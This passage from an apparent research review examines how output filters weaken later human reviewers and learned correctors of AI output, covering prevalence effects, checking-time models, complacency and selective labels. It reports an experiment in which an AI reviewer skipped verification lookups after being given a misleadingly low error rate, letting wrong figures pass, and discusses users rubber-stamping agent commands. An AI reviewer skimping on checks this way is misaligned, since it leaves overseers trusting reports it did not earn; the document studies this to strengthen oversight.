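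With d′ = 2 and equal costs for misses and false alarms, the model predicts that the catch rate would fall from 84% to about 10% as the target rate fell from 50% to 1%. In the 2005 experiment, the catch rate fell only from 93% to 70%. People seem to adjust in the predicted direction but much less than they would if they were minimising a fixed cost, so the fall from 84% to 71% may overstate how much a filter would lower real reviewers' catch rate.

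The mammography results don't look like a pure criterion shift either. A single reader with a fixed d′ whose false alarms fell from 27% to 20% should have missed about 17% of the cancers, up from 12%, but the radiologists missed 30% in the clinic. Earlier quitting or other differences between the clinic and the laboratory could explain the additional misses. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain because they come from only 50 healthy cases. By contrast, Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by Gur and others in which the rate of disease did not change readers' overall ability to tell diseased from healthy cases, but did change the readers' confidence ratings in a way that fits a criterion shift.

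### When rarity does not raise misses

In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) looked for the effect in a medical search task and did not find it. Ten radiologists and ten novices each viewed 2,000 lung scan images, for up to a second per image. Half the images contained no lesion, 40% showed a bulla (an air pocket that is usually harmless), 8% showed a hazy spot that can be early cancer, and 2% showed a cancer.

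The radiologists were better at finding the rarer and more serious lesions. They missed 4.3% of the harmless air pockets, 1.7% of the hazy spots and 1.5% of the cancers. The novices missed 6.7%, 8.7% and 11.5%, respectively. The low-prevalence effect would produce this order, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Nakashima and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants had to name the lesion they saw instead of answering "present" or "absent", which may prevent a habit of answering "absent". Radiologists also know from experience which lesions can kill. Novices in earlier research still missed rare targets after experimenters told them that finding those targets was very important, so Nakashima and colleagues think this knowledge has to come from practice.

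The result is encouraging for catching rare but severe failures, but it is weaker evidence about filters than it seems, because half the images contained some lesion throughout and the radiologists never faced the long runs of clean cases that a filter creates. The task was also easy. Each radiologist saw 40 cancers, and at a 1.5% miss rate, most missed one or none. In 2007, Wolfe's group used a similar mixture of common and rare targets with a present-or-absent answer, and observers missed the rare ones more often.

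Other work on incentives gives the second explanation some support. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same reward. But when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger influence. Telling reviewers that severe failures matter more therefore seems unlikely to remove the effect by itself.

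Other research finds that rarity makes people more willing to say they have found something. Levari and colleagues reported in 2018 that people widen a category when examples of it become rare, an effect they called prevalence-induced concept change. For example, a reviewer who hardly ever sees an abusive reply might start to count a curt one as abusive. In a filtered system, this would cause more false alarms rather than more escapes. In the running example, reviewers would stop 98 more safe outputs a day for each extra percentage point of false alarms, which is more than the 80 failures that reach them.

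Feedback may determine which of these effects appears. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, ran a letter search with and without feedback, with targets in 80% of displays in some blocks and 20% in others. The 106 participants who were told after each display whether they were right missed more targets at the lower rate and gave up sooner. The 98 who received no feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search time, but made more false alarms when targets were rare. Lyu and colleagues (2021) had already pointed to feedback as a factor in tasks where people categorise one item at a time.

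Cox suggests that feedback makes people confident that targets are rare, so they become less willing to report one. Without feedback, they may suspect that they are missing targets and report them more readily. The source is a conference abstract about letters on a screen, and its 20% target rate is far above the failure rates at issue here. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it bears on whether the catch rate of people reviewing AI outputs would fall as it does for radiologists.

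Reviewers can miss more failures when failures are rare, even if nobody tells them how they are doing. Wolfe notes that radiologists and airport screeners get only partial feedback at best, and both groups miss more when targets are rare. They know without feedback that most patients are healthy and most bags are harmless. The same is probably true of reviewers who know that a filter now removes most failures. If reviewers don't know about the filter and rarely learn the outcome of their decisions, concept change seems more likely.

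### From images to text, code and agent actions

The evidence on rare targets comes overwhelmingly from perceptual tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists the tasks where researchers have found this effect: searches for lines and letters, moving displays, driving hazards, baggage X-rays and medical images. Reviewing a chatbot's answer or a proposed database command requires understanding what it means, which none of these tasks tests directly.

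Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, applies the finding to human review of AI-generated text. He writes that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of them. But the paper is theoretical and assumes this, so it adds no evidence that the effect occurs in this kind of review.

The criterion shift probably carries over to reviewing AI output. The signal-detection calculation doesn't depend on images, and a reviewer unsure whether an answer about virology is dangerous has the same reason to consider the base rate as a radiologist unsure about a shadow. Early quitting should matter most for long material. Reviewing a 2,000-line code change or the record of an agent's work over many steps is a search task much like reading a mammogram, because the failure may occupy one line and the reviewer decides when to stop reading. A two-sentence reply leaves little to search,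 so only the criterion is likely to matter.

The size of the effect is much less clear. Airport screeners often spend about six seconds on an image, while a code reviewer may spend many minutes and can run the program. Running the program could raise d′ and make the reviewer less dependent on the base rate, but AI-written text and code can look fluent when they are wrong, which could lower d′. Reviewers also differ. Peltier and Becker cite an experiment with 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them, so an average from the literature may not predict how well a small review team performs.

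The visual experiments still allow a rough estimate for the running example. Mitroff and Biggs found a logarithmic relationship in the game data, which suggests that detection depends on the proportional change in how often a target appears. Suppose the catch rate drops by the same number of percentage points each time the failure rate halves. On this logarithmic scale, a fall from 2% to 0.8% is a little under a quarter as large as a fall from 50% to 1%. The catch rate would then drop by about five points if reviewers behave like the observers in the 2005 experiment, four if they behave like the radiologists, and seven if they behave like the 2007 observers.

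If reviewers catch 80% of failures without a filter, these figures imply that they would catch 73% to 76% of the failures that get past one. Between 19 and 22 failures would then escape each day, compared with 16 if the reviewers' catch rate did not change and 40 with no filter. If the filter stopped only 10% of failures, the catch rate would fall by less than one percentage point, and it would have to fall by just over two points before more failures escaped than with no filter.

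The main doubt is whether the relationship is this smooth at very low rates. Evans and colleagues considered the rise from 0.3% to 1% in their study too small to affect the radiologists, which suggests that a filter's effect could be slight. But the game players were far worse at detecting items with rates below 0.15% than items with rates above 1%, so a strong filter on a model that seldom fails could reduce detection by more than the estimate implies. The estimate also covers only the response to rarity measured in these experiments, all of which required observers to inspect every image. Reviewers at work may decide that a filtered stream no longer needs such close checking.

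## How much checking reviewers do when they expect fewer failures

Reviewers behind a filter may decide to check less, separately from any tendency to overlook failures when they are rare. Careful checking takes time, and a reviewer who knows that a filter has removed most failures has less to gain from checking carefully. Checking less can be sensible, even though reviewers then catch a smaller share of the remaining failures and as many may escape as would without the filter.

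### How long it pays to check

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search that takes time. If an output contains a failure, the time needed to find it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of κ minutes. The chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), so each extra minute adds less to that chance. A failure that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, while one that escapes takes up c minutes later, often of somebody else's time. The reviewer chooses V to minimise the expected total time.

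Let q be the failure rate among the outputs the reviewer sees. After V minutes of checking, a share qe^(−V/κ) of outputs still contains a failure that the reviewer hasn't found. Another minute on every output would find about 1/κ of those failures, and each find saves c − R minutes. Checking stops paying for itself once the share with an unfound failure has dropped to

threshold = κ / (c − R)

The best checking time is κ ln(q/threshold) if q is above the threshold, and zero otherwise.

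Above the threshold, the reviewer therefore always stops checking when the share of outputs with an unfound failure falls to the same level. If failures become rarer, the reviewer stops sooner but lets through as many failures per thousand outputs as before.

In the running example, suppose κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 1,260 minutes, or 21 hours. The threshold is 5/1,250, or 0.4%. Without the filter, 2% of outputs are failures, so reviewers spend about 8.0 minutes on each output and miss 40 failures a day, or 0.4% of the 10,000 outputs. With the filter, 80 of the remaining 9,880 outputs, or about 0.8%, are failures. Reviewers then spend about 3.5 minutes on each output and again miss about 40 failures a day. Their catch rate falls from 80% to 51%, which is almost exactly the break-even rate.

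The filter's only benefit in this case is that it saves time, cutting total checking from about 1,340 hours a day to 580. If reviewers had kept checking for 8 minutes, only 16 failures would have escaped, but the 24 extra catches would have taken about 740 hours of work. That is roughly 32 hours for each catch, and each would have saved only 21 hours. Given the stated value of 21 hours, reviewers are right to stop earlier, and it would be a mistake to blame them for the lower catch rate. An organisation that still wants those 24 catches must think preventing an escape is worth more than 21 hours of work, and it should tell its reviewers so. They would keep checking for 8 minutes behind the filter if they thought it was worth about 52 hours.

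In this model, a stronger filter reduces escapes only if it pushes the failure rate below the threshold, which here means stopping slightly more than 80% of failures. If a filter stopped 170 of the 200 failures, reviewers would have no reason to check anything, and the remaining 30 would all escape.

These figures are a benchmark for what careful reviewers might do, but they don't reliably predict a particular team's behavior. Lijo assumes that an output contains at most one failure, that reviewers raise no false alarms and that repairs always work. The exact result also depends on the exponential detection curve, because the share of escapes changed with the failure rate when Lijo tried other curves. Still, the model's estimate is higher than the 19 to 22 escapes a day that the visual experiments suggested for the same filter.

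### When shorter checks do harm

Reviewers can check too little if they overestimate the filter. Suppose they believe failures are m times rarer than they really are. As long as the reviewers still do some checking, m times as many failures escape as when they know the true rate. Lijo shows that the net loss, after subtracting the time saved, is κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per output.

If reviewers in the running example think the filter leaves 40 failures a day when it actually leaves 80, they spend only a few seconds on each output, and 79 failures escape. Compared with reviewers who know the true rate, they save about 570 hours of checking but lose more than 820 hours to the extra escapes. Reviewers who think failures are ten times rarer than they are can lose 6.7κ minutes per output, compared with 1.4κ for reviewers who think failures are ten times more common than they are.

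Reviewers can also keep expecting few failures after the filter has stopped working. If they don't notice and continue with 3.5-minute checks, 99 failures escape each day, compared with 40 if the filter had never been installed. Some engineers deliberately take reliable services offline from time to time to prevent this kind of dependence.

| Situation in the running example | Checking time per output | Reviewers' catch rate | Escapes a day |
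|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 8.0 minutes | 80% | 40 |
| Filter, and reviewers know the failure rate | 3.5 minutes | 51% | 40 |
| Filter, and reviewers keep their old checking time | 8.0 minutes | 80% | 16 |
| Filter, and reviewers think failures are half as common as they are | 0.1 minutes | 1% | 79 |
| Filter stops working, and reviewers don't know | 3.5 minutes | 51% | 99 |

Shorter checks can do harm even when reviewers know the failure rate, because the model weights severe escapes the same as any others. In the earlier example where the filter stops none of the 10 severe failures, cutting checks from 8 minutes to 3.5 would raise severe escapes from two a day to about five, even though total escapes would stay at about 40.

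A filter that stops the easy failures can also remove the reason for checking, because those failures justified checks that also caught some of the hard ones. Suppose reviewers would take 2 minutes on average to find each of the 120 failures the filter stops, and 10 minutes to find each of the other 80. Without the filter, the best checking time under the same costs is 5.7 minutes per output, and about 52 of the 200 failures escape. With the filter, searching is barely worth the time, so the best checking time falls to a few seconds per output, and 79 of the 80 hard failures escape. Total cost still falls in this example, so whether the result is acceptable depends on how well c reflects the damage an escape does.

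Under Lijo's rule, review can stop altogether only after about 3/threshold outputs have passed a full audit without a single failure, which gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the threshold. In the running example, that means about 750 outputs. A good score on a general benchmark does not replace this audit, because the decision depends on the failure rate in the actual work.

### A test with AI reviewers

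Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. A smaller Claude model drafted short briefs containing nine financial figures about three companies, and Lijo inserted one wrong figure into some of them. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. In its prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. With those values, a full check saves time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

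When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But in 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three quarters of reviews, and at 10% or more it always checked everything.

This abrupt switch could be a problem behind a filter. Suppose an AI reviewer in the running example checked everything when the failure rate was above 1% and nothing when it was below. The filter would lower the rate past that threshold, the reviewer would stop checking, and escapes could rise from almost none to 80 a day.

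Lijo then told the reviewer in its prompt that 3% of drafts contained an error, when the true rate in the set of 40 was 30%. The reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief than when it was given the true rate, and it missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. The 95% interval for that difference is 10 to 35 percentage points. The misses were all due to skipped lookups, since the reviewer corrected the brief whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error.

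Errors still escaped in 17.5% of briefs after Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. It may be safer to leave a reassuring figure out of the prompt. Lijo cites research on AI code review in which removing misleading descriptions restored detection.

This small preprint by one independent author covers a single reviewer model and one kind of task. The prompt stated the costs, so the reviewer was partly following instructions when it skipped checks, although developers could configure a real reviewer the same way. The experiment also couldn't test the most important prediction for filters, that escapes stay constant while the failure rate is above the threshold. Nine lookups found every inserted error, so no errors escaped at the failure rates where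 the reviewer always checked.

### Complacency and effort in people

People who supervise automation may pay less attention to it once they rely on it, which human-factors researchers call complacency. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. Participants also had to notice any malfunctions the system missed. The system's reliability stayed high or stayed low throughout for some participants, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

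After about 20 minutes, participants using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those using automation with variable reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the reliability pattern made no difference. Complacency in this experiment seems to have depended on having other tasks. This fits the checking model, in which checking competes with other uses of a reviewer's time. Full-time reviewers may therefore be less vulnerable to complacency than software developers who approve an agent's actions while working on something else.

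The result suggests that people stop watching a system whose behaviour doesn't change. It doesn't show that high reliability by itself causes complacency, because the constant group includes automation with low reliability. Reviewers could therefore stop watching a filter with a steady catch rate even if that rate is mediocre. Experience may not protect them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

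In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability. One group received recommendations from an algorithm that was right about 85% of the time, a second from one that was right about 75% of the time, a third received perfect recommendations, and a fourth received none. Recruiters knew how accurate their algorithm was.

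Recruiters with the 85% algorithm spent less time on each application and followed its advice more often than those with the 75% algorithm. Dell'Acqua also reports that they judged applicants less accurately, mainly because of the more experienced recruiters. He explains this with a model in which people make an extra effort only when the algorithm leaves them unsure enough. A better algorithm makes them sure more often, so they stop catching the cases it gets wrong.

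The finding about accuracy is weaker than the finding about effort. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published results that recruiters were right 75.4% of the time with the weaker algorithm, 74.4% with the better one and 72.3% with none. The two algorithms differed more clearly on a measure that included recruiters' confidence, but that difference was only just statistically significant. Collins also notes that the instructions described the better algorithm more favourably, so the wording as well as the accuracy figure could have affected recruiters' behaviour.

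He also objects, more basically, that recruiters who had followed the better algorithm every time would have been right in 85% of cases, so on this task they would have done better by intervening less. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people make less effort when they expect good output, but poor evidence that a better algorithm leads to worse decisions. The comparison with filters is also loose, because the recruiters saw a recommendation on every application, while reviewers behind a filter may know only that an output has passed.

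### People overseeing AI agents

Coding agents provide more direct evidence, because they often ask a person to approve each command. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic treats this as a sign that manual review can become a habit. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

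A high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. In the running example, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of outputs without the filter and over 99% with it. Finding out whether users are paying attention requires measuring how they respond to dangerous requests.

In one such test, according to the blog Hyrax, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the later commands were no harder to recognise, the decline came from a change in the testers' behaviour. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its classifier beats manual approval, so an independent repeat would be useful.

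Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual commands without much scrutiny. That is plausible, but users may also reject plans because plans are wrong more often than commands, or because the users prefer another approach. The checking model would predict longer checks of plans in any case, since plans are probably wrong more often than commands and have worse consequences when they are.

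In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 12 regular users of AI when they stop checking its work. Interviewees said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time and when the system had been doing well. These are roughly the factors in Lijo's model. But some said they had stopped checking without realising it, which doesn't look like a deliberate calculation.

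The researchers then watched 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants easily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Their own checks were often too general to reveal these defects.

The study suggests another way a filter could weaken review, although it did not include one. Automatic checks are probably better at removing visible failures than silent ones. One interviewee said that finding an invented citation had "snapped me out of it" and prompted more careful checking. If a filter removes the visible failures, reviewers also lose these reminders to check carefully.

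In Lijo's model, an organisation can reduce escapes by making failures faster to find. Halving κ would lower the threshold from 0.4% to 0.2% and halve the number of escapes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They redesigned the record that an agent shows its user so that it set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

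With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. But the increase in confidence matters because it could lead people to stop checking too early. A tool that speeds up checking and makes outputs look more trustworthy could save time without reducing the number of failures that get through.

### Loss of reviewing skill

Reviewers may also become less able to find failures, even when they try. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents erodes the attention and skill that good oversight needs. This is a position paper that draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

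Colonoscopy provides some of the most direct measurements. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI assistance, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterward. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, other researchers have disputed that AI caused the fall, and the journal has published a correction.

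Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, uses a simple formula for how much practice prevents such a loss. Let h be the share of cases that people work through themselves instead of approving the AI's answer, and π the share in which the AI fails. People gain skill at a rate φπh, because the model assumes that they learn only from failures, and lose it at a rate γ(1 − h). The two balance when

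h = γ / (φπ + γ)

As the AI fails less often, π falls and the share of cases that people must work through rises. With Bauer's values for software development, that share is 75% if the AI fails in 30% of cases. For radiology, where he sets the failure rate at 10%, it is 92%.

Bauer assumed the form of the equation and chose values of φ and γ with a plausible order of magnitude, so these percentages are not measurements. The most doubtful assumption is that people learn nothing from checking a correct output. In an alternative Bauer considers, they learn half as much from a correct output as from a failure, and the requirement for radiology drops from 92% to 67%.

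He thinks the true value is much closer to zero, citing an experiment in which inexperienced radiologists' correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But that experiment measured how wrong suggestions affect decisions, so it provides little evidence about what people learn from checking correct ones.

The assumption makes a large difference to the running example. With Bauer's software values for φ and γ, reviewers would have to work through about 98% of outputs without the filter, and 99% with it, to keep their skill. If correct outputs taught half as much as failures, they would have to work through about 64% without the filter and 65% with it. Either way, a filter on a system that seldom fails adds little to the requirement. Reviewers' skill depends much more on whether they work through the outputs they approve, and the filter could still harm that skill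 if it leads them to think they no longer need to.

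## What learned correctors lose when failures are filtered first

An output filter affects a learned corrector by changing which failures its developers can collect as training examples, rather than by causing boredom or complacency. The corrector may get too few failures to learn from, or an unrepresentative set. Its scores may also stop meaning what they used to, and retraining may make it worse. Developers can often avoid the shortage and the skew by keeping the outputs the filter blocks, but the problems with scores and retraining need different remedies.

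### Fewer examples

If nobody keeps the blocked outputs in the running example, developers can collect 80 failures a day instead of 200. When the filter stops failures at random, this mostly causes delay, because collecting 2,000 failures takes 25 days instead of 10. A corrector that developers retrain on a fixed schedule will have fewer failures to learn from each time. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) cites a general result that a model's excess error scales between 1/n and 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. With 40% as many examples, the excess error would be about 1.6 to 2.5 times as large. This is only a rough guide, since the corrector also learns from safe outputs, which remain plentiful.

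Waiting doesn't help if the filter stops every failure of some type. The corrector then gets no examples of that type until the filter breaks or an attacker gets past it.

A corrector built on a language model may need only a few examples of a new type of failure, because developers can describe the type in writing and generate variations on the cases they have. But a filter can make even a few examples slow to arrive. If the model produces that type of failure twice a day, developers see five cases in two and a half days without a filter, but wait 50 days for five if a filter stops 95% of them.

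Research on filtering training data gives some idea of what a model loses when its training data lacks one kind of bad example. Developers often remove toxic text before training a language model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes toxicity harder to correct later. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making them less toxic. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on one set of prompts, scored from 0 to 100.

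| Correction after the first training stage | Clean data only | 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering of the model's internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Further training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Further training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model that had seen toxic text was worse than the clean model before correction but better after every kind of correction, though only slightly after further training on good answers. Strong steering also damaged its general ability to predict text more than the clean model's. The benefit of steering began to shrink above 10% toxic data.

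Li and colleagues think that when a model is trained on little toxic text, its representation of toxicity overlaps with unrelated concepts, so toxicity is hard to remove without disturbing those concepts. Their models also recognised toxic text better as the share of 4chan data rose, and this finding matters more for a corrector.

These results concern data filters, which determine what a model learns from. An output filter has the same effect only if developers train a later model on the outputs it lets through. The experiment therefore supports keeping some failures in a corrector's training data, but it doesn't show that an output filter harms correction.

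### Skewed examples and missing outcomes

A filter also changes the mix of failures that developers see. In the earlier example with 120 easy failures and 80 hard ones, a filter that stops all the easy ones leaves a training set in which every failure is hard.

Researchers have studied a similar problem under the name *selective labels*, where a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, give examples from bail, lending and hiring. If a lender refuses an applicant, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid the loan. A model trained on past loans learns only about people the lender approved.

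De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, express the difference as two probabilities. Developers want P(Y | X), the chance of outcome Y for a case with features X, but the data give them P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of that outcome among such cases that a decision-maker let through. Chen and colleagues point out that even with unlimited data of this kind, a model's error rate on the labelled cases need not match its error rate on all cases.

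If a system keeps retraining on its own decisions, its mistakes can become permanent. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) describes a group as *censored* when a system refuses its members in every round, so that their outcomes never enter the training data. In one of the paper's simulations, a lender's initial data included nobody from one group who had repaid a loan. The model refused everyone in that group, which was 15% of the population, in every later round.

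The lender could not have detected this from its own records. Chien and colleagues measured the model's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one. On the data the lender collected, the AUC was 0.811, slightly higher than the 0.795 of a system that had started with representative data. On an unbiased sample of the whole population, it was only 0.660, compared with 0.756 for the other system. In another simulation, a single change to the approval rule at the start permanently shut out the same group. The lender's own data again gave a misleadingly high AUC of 0.790, while the true figure was 0.638.

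If developers retrain an output filter only on what it lets through, its mistaken rejections could go uncorrected. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu et al., 2026) describes the same loop in systems where a low-compute model decides which tasks a high-compute model should attempt. When the low-compute model gives a task a low score, the task never runs, so no outcome corrects the score. Letting through a random sample of low-scoring cases and weighting them properly can break the loop.

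Weighting alone is not enough when some kinds of cases never get through. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so the data may contain no released murder defendants to give extra weight to. They propose treating the experts' decision as the correct label wherever experts almost always decide the same way.

For an output filter, this would mean labelling outputs blocked with high confidence as failures without checking them. This would work in the running example because that filter blocks no safe outputs. But if a filter wrongly blocked answers to ordinary medical questions, the corrector would learn the same mistake.

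De-Arteaga and colleagues tested their method on data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the outcome is known only for those. On the real data, the method made no difference to overall performance, probably because workers were rarely confident enough in rejecting a call for the method to apply. In a partly simulated version with many confident rejections, a model trained only on observed outcomes did much worse, but this showed only when the test included the rejected cases. The skew from an output filter is likewise probably minor if the filter always stops only a small part of the traffic.

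A lender can never observe how a loan it refused would have turned out, but a blocked AI answer still exists, and someone can read it and decide whether it was a failure. If developers keep blocked outputs, the obstacles to labeling them are mostly storage, privacy and reviewers' time.

Some information is harder to recover. If a filter blocks the user's prompt, the model never produces an output to label. Developers can run the prompt later in isolation, but the model may answer differently than it would have in the original setting. If a filter cuts off an answer while the model is writing it, the fragment may not show whether the rest would have been dangerous. Some harms are visible only after an action takes effect. A reviewer reading a blocked command to delete files may be unable to tell whether anyone still needed them. Developers could answer some of these questions by running tests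 in a realistic copy of the system, though building one may be expensive.

### What a score means after filtering

Many correctors give each output a score that estimates its chance of being a failure. Suppose these scores are accurate without a filter, so that 200 outputs scored at 50% include 100 failures and 100 safe outputs. A filter that stops 60% of failures at random and no safe outputs leaves 40 failures and 100 safe outputs. An output that scores 50% now has a 40/140 chance of being a failure, or about 29%.

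The general rule is simplest in odds, the number of failures for each safe output. If the filter stops a share f of failures at random and no safe outputs, then

new odds = old odds × (1 − f)

For a score p, the new chance of failure is p(1 − f)/(1 − pf).

| Corrector's score | Chance of failure behind a filter that stops 60% at random |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 71% | 50% |
| 90% | 78% |
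| 99% | 98% |

The order of the scores doesn't change, so if the corrector blocks everything above a fixed score, it catches the same share of the remaining failures as before. But a larger share of the outputs it blocks are safe.

Developers can correct the scores without retraining by multiplying the odds by 1 − f. They must then decide, as the cost-minimising reviewer did earlier, whether to move the blocking threshold too. If they correct the scores but still block only above 50%, blocking an output takes more evidence, and more failures get through.

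The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose developers train a corrector on outputs that have passed the filter, and then the filter stops working. The odds of failure are now 2.5 times what the corrector's scores imply, so an output that scores 50% has a 71% chance of being a failure. The corrector will let through outputs that its developers would want it to block.

Real filters rarely remove failures at random. Let f(x) be the share of failures with features x that the filter stops, and g(x) the share of safe outputs with the same features that it stops. For outputs with those features, the filter multiplies the odds by

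(1 − f(x)) / (1 − g(x))

Suppose the filter stops every easy failure and no hard ones, and the corrector can tell which type an output resembles. An output that resembles an easy failure but passes the filter is certainly safe, whatever its score. For an output that resembles a hard failure, f(x) is zero, so a score of 50% still means a 50% chance of failure. Multiplying all the odds by 0.4, the average for this filter, would lower that score to 29% and make the corrector too lenient on hard failures, the only ones that remain.

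Sometimes the scores need no correction. For example, if a filter blocks every output that contains a certain phrase, and the corrector's input also includes the phrase, the filter doesn't change what a score means for the outputs without it. In the formula, f(x) and g(x) are equal wherever outputs still get through. Scores become wrong when the filter uses information about failures that the corrector lacks. In the running example, the filter stops failures but lets through safe outputs that look similar. A single correction factor can be badly wrong, so developers need to check scores against labelled outputs of each important type.

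### When retraining doesn't help

Correcting the output of an early component can cause new errors in later ones. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) retell an example from an image-captioning system in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*. One model lists the objects in a picture, a second writes possible captions, and a third picks the best. For a picture of a teddy bear on a keyboard, the first model listed a computer that wasn't there, and the final caption put the bear on a computer. When researchers corrected the list by hand, the new caption mentioned a person who wasn't there either.

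Kästner and colleagues say the exact cause is hard to establish. They note that later models sometimes learn to compensate for common mistakes in their inputs, which may explain why better inputs don't always help.

Wu and colleagues show that retraining the later models on the new inputs does not always solve the problem. They define a *self-defeating improvement* as a change that makes one model better on its own test but makes at least one later model worse, even after all the later models are retrained. The tests stay fixed.

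To explain how this happens, they divide a later model's error, beyond the lowest error that any system could achieve, into three parts:

- Upstream error is the part that even an ideal later model could not avoid, given what the earlier model passes on. A blunt filter could raise it by discarding information that the corrector needs.
- Downstream approximation error arises when the developers' chosen type of model is too simple to make the best use of its inputs. For example, a small classifier might recognise obvious failures but be unable to represent the rules that separate subtle ones from safe outputs.
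- Downstream estimation error arises because training uses a limited number of examples and an imperfect procedure. A filter could raise it by leaving fewer failures to learn from, or by leaving failures that take more examples to learn.

A self-defeating improvement has to raise at least one of these parts by more than the others fall.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a vision system of the kind a self-driving car might use. One model compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates how far each point shifts between them, which indicates how far away the point is. The system turns these estimates into a three-dimensional map, which separate detectors use to find cars and pedestrians. The researchers changed how they trained the first model, which lowered its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, and then retrained detectors of two designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet.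 The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects without raising false alarms.

| Detector | With the original distance model | With the improved one |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained only on nearby people | 30.5 | 34.2 |
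| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained only on nearby people | 44.1 | 46.1 |

The improved distance model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower scores for cars to upstream error, because most cars in the images were fairly far away. Those scores fell by only about one point, so they are weaker evidence than the seven-point fall for one pedestrian detector.

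That fall needs a different explanation, because the pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new distance model was better. But the detectors had also trained on people farther away, whose outlines had become noisier. Wu and colleagues think this made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they left distant people out of the training set, the new distance model improved both detectors, though Point-RCNN's score of 34.2 was still slightly below the 34.4 it had achieved in the original system.

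In this case, removing some training examples solved the problem. A filter might similarly help a corrector if it removed confusing cases that the corrector never needs to handle. The comparison is loose, though, because the distance model changes the input for every image, while a filter removes some cases and leaves the rest unchanged.

A filter can also be worth having even if it is self-defeating in Wu and colleagues' sense. A corrector retrained behind the filter may become worse at catching the same failures, but more failures will escape only if its catch rate on the failures that the filter misses drops below the break-even rate.

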